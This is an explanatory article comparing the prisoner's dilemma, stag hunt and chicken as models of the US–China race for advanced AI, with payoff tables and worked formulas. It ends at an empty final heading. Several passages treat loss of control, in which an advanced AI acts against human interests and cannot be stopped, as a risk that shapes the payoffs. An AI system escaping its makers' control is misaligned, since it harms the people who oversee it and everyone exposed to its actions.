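# Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken as Models of the US–China AI Contest

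## What are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken?

The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each model has two players, each with two possible moves. Both players would gain from cooperating but may fail to do so. Scholars of international politics began using these games during the Cold War to study arms races and crises. Analysts now apply them to the contest between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work.

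Politicians mostly call the US–China AI contest a race. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. Babic and Wong (2026) object to the word in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* and argue that the contest looks more like a stag hunt. The choice of game matters because a policy that works in one can fail badly in another.

### Two moves and four payoffs

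The simple model treats the US and Chinese governments as single decision-makers that can each hold back or race. Holding back means limiting or slowing the development of advanced AI. The strictest form is a moratorium on training more powerful systems. In a milder form, developers keep training them, but more slowly and with a larger share of their money and staff devoted to safety. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, at the expense of safety.

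Real policies lie on a scale between these two moves, and the governments may not agree on where holding back ends. A model with two clearly labelled moves leaves out that difficulty. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which had markedly different ideas of what counted as a breach of détente.

Two moves each make four possible outcomes, and four letters stand for what an outcome is worth to one of the players:

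- T is its payoff when it races alone.
- R is its payoff when both hold back.
- P is its payoff when both race.
- S is its payoff when it holds back alone.

The letters T, R, P and S stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, the names used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A government's payoff includes everything it cares about. For AI, that includes military and economic advantage and the risk of losing control, in which an advanced system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it.

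In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst. The numbers are only ranks, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good.

Analysts can easily overlook one of the four outcomes. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

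### Two questions that sort the games

Suppose a government asks itself two things. Would we race if the rival held back? That compares T with R. Would we race if the rival raced? That compares P with S. The answers do most of the sorting:

| Race if the rival holds back? | Race if the rival races? | Game | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S |
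| Yes | Yes | Deadlock | T, P, R, S |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt | R, T, P, S |
| Yes | No | Chicken | T, R, S, P |
| No | No | Harmony | R, S, T, P |

A government that would choose to race whether its rival races or holds back is in a prisoner's dilemma if it prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, and in deadlock if it prefers the mutual race.

Jervis writes that the prisoner's dilemma has both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. A government's offensive incentive is to race to get ahead of a rival that is holding back, and its defensive incentive is to race to avoid falling behind a rival that is racing. The stag hunt has only the defensive incentive. By the same reasoning, chicken has only the offensive incentive, and harmony has neither.

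Babic and Wong instead sort situations by the kind of resource at stake. They associate a race with a resource that only one side can enjoy and neither can withhold from the other, and a stag hunt with one that both can enjoy but an owner can withhold. Their evidence includes the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and run. This is not the usual definition, and it doesn't settle which game the countries are playing. Two countries could share every existing AI model and each still prefer to be the only one racing to build the next. T would then exceed R, so the game would not be a stag hunt.

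### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that was exploring how game theory might apply to nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge. In the AI contest, staying silent stands for holding back, and confessing stands for racing.

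In this table, and in those that follow, the first number is the American payoff and the second the Chinese.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 from holding back and 4 from racing, so it should race. If China races, the United States gets 1 from holding back and 2 from racing, so again it should race. Game theorists call such a move dominant because it beats the alternative whatever the other player does. China faces the same payoffs, so it should race too. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have got 3 each by holding back.

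The mutual race is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. If both countries show restraint, either can raise its payoff in the table from 3 to 4 by racing. If only one races, the other can go from 1 to 2 by racing too. If both race, a country that switches to restraint drops from 2 to 1.

For this argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Washington's beliefs about Beijing make no difference, because racing is the better reply to anything Beijing might do.

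### Deadlock

Change one comparison, so that each country would rather have both race than both hold back, and the table becomes:

| Deadlock | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is the dominant strategy here too, and mutual racing is again the only equilibrium. But both countries do better this way than under mutual restraint, getting 3 each instead of 2, so they have nothing to bargain over. Oye notes that even one country with these preferences rules out a deal, because no agreement to hold back could then benefit both.

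Deadlock gets less attention than the prisoner's dilemma, partly because theorists find it less interesting. Oye passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who sees conflict should consider whether the parties have any common interest before asking why they failed to act on one. This is hard to do when studying AI, because two countries in deadlock behave exactly like two countries in a prisoner's dilemma and differ only in how they rank mutual cooperation, which hasn't happened.

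### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. Any hunter can leave to chase a hare, which he likes less but can catch alone. If he does, the stag escapes and those who stayed get nothing.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
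| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, the United States does best by matching China's move. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 from holding back and 3 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 from holding back and 2 from racing. Neither move is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race. A country that abandons restraint on its own falls from 4 to 3, and one that stops racing on its own falls from 2 to 1. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but they can get stuck in the race.

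(Theorists differ slightly over the ranking. Jervis and Oye both put racing alone above the mutual race, as this table does, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows the two to tie or to change places. The two equilibria survive either way.)

Jervis suggests that a hunter may abandon the stag hunt, even though catching the stag is everybody's first choice, because he fears that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't control his impulses, or thinks a third member of the group is unreliable. Voicing this fear makes things worse. The others then expect him to leave and become more likely to leave themselves, which gives him more reason to go.

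How much doubt it takes for a hunter to choose the hare depends on the size of the payoffs, not just their ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and waiting alone for the stag is worth 0. A hunter who thinks his partner is equally likely to stay or leave expects an average of 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, so he takes the hare. In general, at even odds, the safer move has the higher expected payoff whenever T + P is greater than R + S.

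A very cautious player might consider only the worst outcome of each move. In the table above, that is 1 for holding back and 2 for racing, so such a player always races. This rule makes sense against an opponent who gains only from the player's losses, but much less sense in a stag hunt, where the other player may be happy to see the player do well.

The two countries may rank the outcomes differently, and both can end up racing even if only one of them would race against a rival that held back. Suppose China has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, the United States has those of a stag hunt, and Washington knows this. China will race whatever the United States does. The United States would hold back if China did, but it would rather race than hold back alone. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

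### Chicken and harmony

The philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell made chicken famous in strategic debate. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Russell (1959) compared the nuclear "brinkmanship" of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, to a dare among young drivers. Two drivers speed towards each other along the white line of a long straight road, and whoever swerves first loses face. Swerving corresponds to holding back.

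| Chicken | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 from holding back and 4 from racing, and so races. If China races, it gets 2 from holding back and 1 from racing, and so holds back. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, since either country could go from 3 to 4 by racing, and neither is the mutual race, since either could go from 1 to 2 by giving way. The two equilibria are the lopsided ones, in which one country races and the other yields. They are equally stable, and the countries disagree about which they want. (Chicken and the stag hunt each have a further equilibrium in which both players choose at random with suitable odds.)

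The table applies to AI only if a government regards a mutual race as the worst possible outcome, worse even than letting its rival win.

In harmony the difficulty disappears:

| Harmony | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 from holding back and 2 from racing. If China races, the United States gets 3 from holding back and 1 from racing. Holding back is dominant for both countries, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. Oye's illustration is an economist who thinks open trade is best for a country whatever its partners do. If everyone thought this, trade negotiations would be unnecessary. Likewise, an AI treaty would be unnecessary if both governments thought racing was reckless whatever the other did.

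The tables show that seeing two countries race is not enough to tell which game they are playing. The mutual race is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock and the stag hunt. It can also happen in chicken, if each side wrongly expects the other to give way.

### How the games entered international politics

O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls it a myth that game theory shaped American nuclear strategy in the 1950s. Many historians believe it did, but O'Neill's evidence is fairly strong. A survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government, published in 1971, found two mathematicians among them. Russell used the driving dare as an analogy in 1957, but chicken had no payoff table until Anatol Rapoport, another peace activist, drew one up in 1965. By then, in O'Neill's account, the main nuclear doctrines were already in place.

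Kenneth Waltz used the stag hunt in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) to illustrate how hard it is for states to act on common interests when no authority stands above them. Oye observes that Rousseau had used it to show nearly the opposite, that people could cooperate to meet a passing need without any lasting obligation. Both readings fit the payoff table, which has one equilibrium where both players cooperate and another where neither does.

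Glenn Snyder compared two of the games in "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics" (1971). According to *The Deterrence Project*, a description of the research files behind that work, the article began as the first in a series of working papers, alongside thirteen case studies. Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing later wrote a book that reinterpreted bargaining in international crises in terms of each side's payoffs.

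Jervis paired the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt instead, and applied both to armaments. In his stag hunt, a state most prefers mutual disarmament, followed by being armed while others are not, an arms competition, and being disarmed alone. He also treated the payoffs as changeable, arguing that restraint becomes more likely as R and S rise, as T and P fall, and as each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. A large enough change turns one game into another. For example, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if R rises above T. Any label analysts give the AI contest therefore describes its current payoffs, and a new technical discovery or treaty could make that label obsolete.

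### What each label implies for policy

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not produce cooperation. A government certain that its rival would hold back would still race, because racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. Holding back first doesn't help either, because the rival still does best by racing. The remedy is enforcement. Jervis notes that each side would give up its own power to defect if the other had to do the same. No world government can compel the two countries, so they would have to rely on inspections and on penalties they could impose themselves.

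A penalty for racing alone lowers T, the payoff for doing so. Once T drops below R, the payoff for mutual restraint, the game is a stag hunt. This is an improvement, but the mutual race is still an equilibrium, and the fear of being left behind remains. Oye also warns that a state that unilaterally limits what it could gain by cheating may make itself easier to cheat.

Reassurance is the natural policy in a stag hunt. Neither government wants to exploit the other, so threats are mostly irrelevant, and each side instead needs reason to believe that the other will hold back. Inspections still help, but more by providing that evidence than by catching offenders. Going first also helps a great deal, because if one country visibly holds back, the other's better reply is to do the same. A government that can foresee this has good reason to begin. Babic and Wong's proposals, which centre on multilateral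 institutions and ways of settling disputes, make most sense with these payoffs.

In chicken, a government gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what. The rival must then choose between a payoff of 2 for yielding and 1 for racing, so it should yield. But both governments can try this, and if both commit themselves to racing, both get 1. Repeated encounters may make matters worse, according to Oye, because a driver may refuse to swerve today to earn a reputation that will make others swerve tomorrow. Policy in chicken therefore has to include crisis management as well as shows of resolve. Governments need to keep channels of communication open and leave each side a way to back down late without humiliation.

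Advice for chicken can conflict with advice for the stag hunt. If a president vows that his country will build the most advanced AI first, whatever the consequences, a rival with chicken payoffs has reason to give way, but one with stag hunt payoffs has reason to start racing.

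## What decides whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether the payoff for racing alone (T) is higher than the payoff for mutual restraint (R). The rival's trustworthiness doesn't affect this comparison, because both payoffs assume the rival is holding back.

*A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a 2018 essay, argued that the factors shaping the payoffs determine which game two countries play. Later models express this idea in formulas, including one from RAND and one from LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated the dangers of AI. These two models give similar tests but define holding back differently, which can change whether the race counts as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

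### RAND's model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. A country can hold back by developing AGI at a baseline pace, or race by taking resources away from reducing risks. One of the two is certain to build AGI first, whatever they choose, so holding back means building it more carefully rather than not building it.

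Four quantities fix the payoffs:

- A is what the first country to build AGI gains.
- B is what the other country gains, by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country which holds back still finishes first when its rival races. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost of the danger that racing creates.

The danger includes loss of control, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability that leads to war between great powers. Each country bears all of c if either one races, even if the slower one finishes first.

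If both hold back, each has an even chance of finishing first, so R = (A + B)/2. If both race, the chances are still even but each country also pays c, so P = (A + B)/2 − c. A country that races alone finishes first with probability 1 − x, and a country that holds back alone does so with probability x:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first bracket is how much racing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first, and the second is how much better it is to finish first than second. Their product is the expected gain from racing alone. If this gain exceeds c, T is higher than R and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas if c is larger, they are in a stag hunt.

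Suppose A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. A country that races alone raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%, and finishing first is worth 60 more than finishing second. The expected gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the boundary between the two games lies at c = 12.

| Payoff | c = 5 | c = 12 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 77 | 70 | 62 |
| R (both hold back) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| P (both race) | 65 | 58 | 50 |
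| S (holds back alone) | 53 | 46 | 38 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Boundary | Stag hunt |

The other two comparisons always come out the same way. R is higher than P by c, so the countries cannot be in deadlock as long as racing adds some danger. P is higher than S by 12, the same number that marks the boundary, however large c is. Once the rival races, the danger exists whatever the country does, so holding back would only give up its even chance of finishing first.

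The model's assumptions therefore exclude deadlock, chicken and harmony from the start, so the model is not evidence that these games fail to describe AI. If a second racer made disaster more likely, for instance, chicken would become possible. Abraham and colleagues also mention that a country might do better by coming second and learning from the leader. B would then exceed A, and holding back would be better whatever the other country did, which would make the game harmony.

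The boundary depends on the odds of winning and on how much the loser gains. If a country that holds back wins only 10% of the time, rather than 30%, the boundary doubles to 24. If the loser gains 80 instead of 40, because the winner shares the benefits, the boundary drops to 4. At c = 5, that drop would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though AI would be no more dangerous than before.

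Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a contest between the benefits of being first and the risks of acceleration, but their formula counts only a fifth of the benefit, because a country that races alone improves its odds of finishing first by only 20 percentage points. When c = 20 in the table, finishing first is worth 60 more than finishing second. A fifth of that is 12, which is less than the danger of 20, so the game is a stag hunt. A policymaker who weighed the whole prize against the danger would conclude too often that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

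At c = 13, the game is just past the boundary into a stag hunt, but cooperation is still hard. A country that holds back gains 1 if its rival does the same and loses 12 if its rival races, so it would need to be very confident that its rival would hold back before taking the risk.

### The LessWrong model

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes a choice between building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and not building it at all. If neither country builds it, nothing changes, and each gets 0. The other outcomes depend on four quantities:

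- W is the payoff from winning the race and keeping control of the AI.
- L is the payoff when the rival wins and keeps control. It is negative.
- D is the payoff to both countries if the winner loses control. It is negative too.
- p is the probability that the winner loses control.

A country that builds alone is sure to win. If both build, each has an even chance. The first superintelligence settles the matter, because the author assumes that it could defeat any later one or prevent its creation. The payoffs are therefore:

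- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Racing alone beats mutual restraint when T is above zero, which happens when (1 − p)W is greater than p|D|. Here |D| is the size of the disaster without its minus sign. Collecting the terms in p gives the boundary:

p = W/(W + |D|)

Below this probability the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt.

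Suppose victory is worth W = 1, defeat L = −1 and disaster D = −9. The boundary is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If p is 5%, a country that races alone expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, which is better than 0. If p is 20%, it expects 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, which is worse.

| Payoff | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| R (both hold back) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
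| P (both race) | −0.45 | −0.90 | −1.80 |
| S (holds back alone) | −1.40 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Boundary | Stag hunt |

The boundary depends only on the ratio of how bad disaster is to how good victory is. If the two are equal in size, the boundary is a 50% probability of disaster, and if disaster is 99 times larger, it is 1%. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the post quotes and tries to rebut, claims that rivals can't deter each other from building AGI unless the probability of disaster is well above 50%. That would be about right for a government that thought losing control of the future, and perhaps human extinction, was only as bad as victory is good.

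Some people may come close to thinking this. A reader commenting on the post points out that the winner might gain the resources of the whole reachable universe, which could make W larger than |D|. The reader also says that fast AI progress could decide whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives more or less indefinitely. The author replies that most government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account. That seems right for now, but politicians' thinking could change.

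### Why the cost of losing drops out

L does not appear in the boundary formula because the formula compares racing alone, where the country is the only one building superintelligence, with mutual restraint, where nobody is. The country doesn't lose to its rival in either case. This is surprising, because the usual argument for racing is that losing to China (or, seen from Beijing, to the United States) would be intolerable.

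The harm from losing affects P and S instead. Suppose p is 20% and the harm from defeat is 5 rather than 1. T is still −1.00 and R is still 0, so the game remains a stag hunt. But P falls from −1.80 to −3.40, and S falls from −2.60 to −5.80. A country that holds back while its rival races now does 2.40 worse than if it had raced too, three times the previous difference. A government that fears defeat more therefore needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, but it has no more reason to race if it knows its rival is holding back.

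A milder defeat can change the game in the other direction. Suppose L = 0, because the winner would treat the loser well, and p is only 1%. A mutual race is then worth about 0.41 to each country, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. T is 0.90 and S is −0.09, so the countries are in deadlock. Governments that thought superintelligence almost safe and a rival's victory tolerable would therefore have no reason to agree to stop.

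### A slowdown and a moratorium can be different games

In RAND's model, the boundary between the two games depends partly on the loser's payoff, B. A worse defeat makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Lowering B from 40 to −100 would raise the boundary in the earlier example from 12 to 40.

The models reach different results because holding back can mean either a moratorium or a slowdown. Neither country wins under a moratorium, but under the slowdown in RAND's model, both still develop AGI and each comes second half the time. A country can therefore lose the race even when both sides keep their promises, and it lowers its chance of losing if it races while the other holds back. Fear of defeat is a reason to cheat on a slowdown, but not on a moratorium that both sides are known to be keeping.

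The whole risk of losing control also counts against racing if the alternative is a moratorium, but only the part that extra care would remove counts if the alternative is a slowdown. Suppose the LessWrong stakes still apply, with a 20% chance of disaster if either country races, but one of the two will build superintelligence whatever happens. Suppose also that care lowers the danger only to 18%, and that a country that holds back alone still wins 30% of the time.

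If both countries slow down, their chances of victory and defeat cancel, and the 18% chance of disaster leaves each with an expected payoff of −0.18 × 9 = −1.62. A country that races alone expects 0.80 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.20 × 9 = −1.48, which is slightly better, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the same beliefs about victory, defeat and disaster, a moratorium would have been a stag hunt. The slowdown also becomes a stag hunt if care can bring the chance of disaster when both slow down below about 16.4%.

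So countries may be less tempted to cheat on a strict agreement than on a mild one. A mild agreement may be easier to negotiate, but in this example each country would want to break it even if it was certain that the other was complying.

### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. He considers an arms-control agreement extremely unstable because each country would have an incentive to abandon it and sprint to superintelligence before anyone could stop it, and would fear that others would do the same.

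These are the offensive and defensive incentives that Jervis distinguished, and only the offensive one separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. An essay in Lawfare describes, and rejects, a similar argument that the first country to build highly capable AI might dominate the world forever, while the loser would at best live under its domination. The prospect of losing (L) gives neither side a reason to break a moratorium that the other is keeping, but the prospect of dominating (W) can, because T is above R if domination is valuable enough compared with disaster.

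Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful. A country can build a nuclear weapon without firing it, and its rival can retaliate if it does fire. With superintelligence, he argues, building and firing are the same act, and a rival that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. This removes the usual deterrent. Proponents of the stag hunt model reply that the danger of losing control can take the place of retaliation. It lowers T without any action by the rival, as long as the attacker believes the danger is real.

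The argument from *relative gains* is harder to answer. A state's relative gains are how well it does compared with its rivals, rather than in absolute terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a concern about relative position, since a Chinese government that cared only about its own safety and income might accept second place.

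Suppose that a government's payoff is its own result minus half of its rival's, and that p is 20%. In the LessWrong model, a country that races alone gets −1.00 and leaves its rival with −2.60. Its adjusted payoff is −1.00 + 1.30 = 0.30, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing gives −0.90 and holding back gives −2.10. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. The value of p below which the game is a prisoner's dilemma rises from 10% to 25%. A government that cared only about the gap between the two countries would race at any p below 100%, because disaster would hurt both equally and leave the gap unchanged.

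Defenders of the stag hunt model can answer that this arithmetic counts extinction as a draw. A government may well care about its standing relative to a surviving rival, but it is unlikely to take comfort in its rival's destruction if it is destroyed too. If the subtraction applies only when the winner keeps control, racing alone comes to 0.80 × 1.5 − 0.20 × 9 = −0.60, and the game is a stag hunt again. The boundary between the two games is then about 14%, and it rises only to about 18% for a government that subtracts the whole of its rival's result in this way. Relative gains therefore make a prisoner's dilemma more likely, but they decide the matter only for a government that would accept disaster as long as its rival suffered equally.

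Another argument for the prisoner's dilemma is that whoever races keeps the gains but shares the danger with everyone else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes this problem among companies. A firm that deploys AI agents without properly checking their work keeps the profit, while much of the risk falls on the rest of society. A September 2026 opinion column in the Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that they, like companies, can't slow down because of their rivals.

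The argument about companies applies less well to countries than it seems to. In both formal models, a country that races suffers the full harm a disaster does to it, even if other countries are also in danger, and this can make T lower than R. A company, by contrast, can lose no more than it owns. A country is in a similar position only when the harms fall mostly abroad. Abraham and colleagues allow for this when they note that one country may be better than another at pushing the risks of AGI onto others.

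Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which economic growth is highest when both cooperate but sabotage is the dominant policy for each. Several additions to the model, including the prospect of sudden new weapons and of preemptive strikes, make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear when Root includes existential risks that build up over time, so the initial prisoner's dilemma depends on leaving those risks out.

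### The case for the stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the argument for racing by using two assumptions that they think its supporters need. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions.

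One danger is war, because a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to stop its rival's project before it is finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike against data centres or chip factories. The rival could retaliate, but the government might prefer that risk to permanent defeat.

Loss of control is another risk of racing. An AI system that could defeat any army would be an existential threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. Its capabilities would also have to improve extremely fast, or other countries would keep pace and the advantage would not be decisive. Engineers would then have little time to devise new methods of control, and in a race their government would be diverting resources from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, only that it is more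 likely and more harmful if superintelligence is as powerful as the case for racing requires.

The last danger they describe is concentrated power at home. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it to overpower their own country's institutions, which would make a coup much easier. The United States might lose its democracy by winning a race against China that was meant to protect liberal democracy. A rushed, secret project would leave little room for public oversight.

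Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither build superintelligence, and that each would hold back if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back (R), 2 if it alone builds (T), 1 if both build (P) and 0 if it alone holds back (S). Their printed table gives the column player's payoff first, and would describe a harmony game if read in the usual order. The numbers show how each country ranks the outcomes and are not estimates.

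Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race is a stag hunt relies heavily on the assumption that governments want only survival. Such a government races to avoid defeat, and winning gives it only the safety it would have had if nobody had raced. In the LessWrong model, this sets both W and the boundary at 0, so any danger at all makes the race a stag hunt, and they can leave the size of the danger open. For a government that wants supremacy for its own sake, W is positive and the size of the danger matters. Their argument is therefore strong against people who would race only in self-defence, but weaker against people who want supremacy.

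If the same rapid progress creates both the prize (W) and the danger (p), the two should rise together. This weakens a common argument for the prisoner's dilemma, because people who stress the size of the prize tend to treat the danger separately. Suppose that p is 15% and W is 1, which is a stag hunt on the LessWrong stakes. Doubling W alone would raise the boundary between the two games to about 18% and produce a prisoner's dilemma. If the faster progress behind the larger prize also raises p to 25%, the game remains a stag hunt.

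Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as losing control. So it builds, accepting a 10% chance of the worst outcome to avoid a 20% chance. This is still consistent with a stag hunt, because the United States races out of doubt about China. If it were sure that China would not build, it would hold back, since building would carry a 10% chance of disaster and holding back would carry none.

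In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make verification central to any agreement. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is close to hopeless for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it will spread through both. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a project to build it would probably need the very largest data centres, and a country could keep its military systems in other buildings. They concede that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread the work across many sites or to do it with far less computing power.

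RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* makes a good objection to relying on shared fear. A state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it helps cause has some reason not to cheat. But if it would cheat to reach AGI first, only the prospect of detection will deter it. Detection also depends on domestic oversight, since a government that can't see what its own AI companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. Two countries with stag hunt payoffs could therefore fail to cooperate because neither could show that it was holding back.

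Other writers arrive at the stag hunt, or something close to it, for different reasons. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the AI contest is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good for a country even from a selfish point of view. The title refers to the horse that the Trojans brought into their own city, which ruined them. If racing alone would leave a country worse off than mutual restraint, T is below R and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

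Grace's claim could go further than a stag hunt. If racing were a mistake whatever the rival did, the game would be harmony, and a country could safely stop first. The best objection is that in both formal models, a country whose rival is already racing does better by racing too (P > S), since it can't escape the danger by holding back. For the game to be harmony, the second racer would have to add enough danger of its own to outweigh its better chance of winning.

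For Babic and Wong, the stag is partly commerce that benefits both countries and partly avoiding mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one side overestimates the threat from the other. These benefits would raise R. In RAND's model, a benefit available only under mutual restraint affects the test in the same way as greater danger. When c is 5, the example is a prisoner's dilemma, but an extra benefit of 8 would raise R from 70 to 78, just above the payoff of 77 from racing alone.

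It is hard to find a benefit that countries enjoy *only* under mutual restraint. Babic and Wong open their article with President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 processors to China for a 25% fee. That decision allowed trade in AI hardware between countries that were already competing hard. Benefits that continue during a race add about as much to T and P as to R, so they leave the game unchanged. Avoiding a dangerous crisis fits Babic and Wong's argument better, because a race plausibly makes one more likely.

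Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational for a state only if it expects its rival to show restraint too. Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), bears on that expectation because it argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

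Robin Young's paper *Who's Driving?* (2025) is hard to place in either camp. *Multipolar Trap*, an online research summary, quotes it as warning that "without intervention, AGI development may become a prisoner’s dilemma". Abraham and colleagues group Young with researchers who looked for conditions that make cooperation stable and recommended an international body to verify safe development and penalise cheating. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agreement with large enough penalties could turn a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries into a stag hunt.

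The most serious objection to the stag hunt model is that it requires both governments to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the risks the same way, and they list this assumption among their model's limitations. Kyle Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers worry less than American AI companies do about AI threatening humanity's existence. These policymakers appear to think that rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off, and Chan asks why they would agree to slow down if no crisis is near.

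Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, with the LessWrong stakes for both. Beijing expects 0.50 from racing alone and 0 from mutual restraint, so it races. Washington would have held back if Beijing had, but it now expects −1.80 from racing and −2.60 from holding back alone, so it races too. Mutual restraint could hold only if Beijing's estimate rose above 10%, or if an agreement penalized racing alone enough to deter Beijing.

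## When would the AI race be a game of chicken?

The AI race is a game of chicken if each country would race against a rival that held back, but would hold back against a rival that raced. The second condition requires the payoff from holding back while the rival races (S) to be higher than the payoff when both race (P). RAND's model and the LessWrong model can never meet this requirement, because both assume that one country racing creates as much danger as two, so holding back against a racing rival makes a country no safer.

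### When a second racer adds danger

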